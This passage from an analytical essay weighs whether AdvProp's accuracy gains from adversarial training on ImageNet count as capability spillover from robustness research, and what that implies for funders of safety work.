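The argument for counting the gains as spillover is that AdvProp drew on knowledge from defence research, which its lead developer had gained by building defences. Judging each project only by its declared aim would miss this contribution, along with most capability gains from safety research, because the people who exploit a safety technique usually have aims other than safety.

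The opposing view is that AdvProp and PyramidAT were capabilities research that used a technique from robustness research. Their developers openly sought higher accuracy and gave up resistance to attack to get it. People can find other uses for nearly any technique, so on this view it makes little sense to hold defence researchers responsible for what others do with published work. Hendrycks and Mazeika took roughly this position when they left later language-model gains out of their assessment of the 2017 work.

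It is also possible that mixed training on clean and adversarial images never belonged to safety research. It was a regularizer from the start, so AdvProp looks like an old idea that needed larger networks and weaker attacks to succeed.

This last account fits the history of mixed training best, but it explains less about the auxiliary layers and multi-step attacks, which draw more on defence research. The fairest description is probably that an idea with two purposes from the beginning benefited from several years of work on one of them. That is spillover, but in a much weaker sense than the case that would most worry Hendrycks and Mazeika, in which a project funded and carried out for safety raises capabilities that would not otherwise have improved. Fast AdvProp comes closest to that case, but its gain in clean accuracy may not be real.

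### Implications for robustness research as a whole

AdvProp refutes the claim that adversarial training can only reduce capabilities. It also shows that methods researchers develop for a safety benchmark can improve capabilities even if the benchmark has a low correlation with capability. A funder who wants to avoid capability gains would have to consider how a method performs in its intended use and how others could adapt it.

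One case can't show how often robustness research improves accuracy, especially one that became known because its result was unusual. Most defences still lower clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues rated adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading machine learning conferences in 2021, so a few methods that raise accuracy would be a small share of the field's output.

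Adversarial training has also produced gains outside image classification. Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved machine translation, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite gains for language models. These examples suggest that "one-off" is too strong, but they don't show how large the combined effect is. Measuring that would require tracing which later systems used methods from a representative sample of robustness papers, including the many that led to nothing.

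For ImageNet itself, the effect on capabilities was small and brief. If this were typical, capability gains would be a weak reason to avoid funding robustness research. But uptake was low partly because the attack adds compute to training and image classification already has good alternatives. A technique that needed little extra compute and had no substitute could spread much further.
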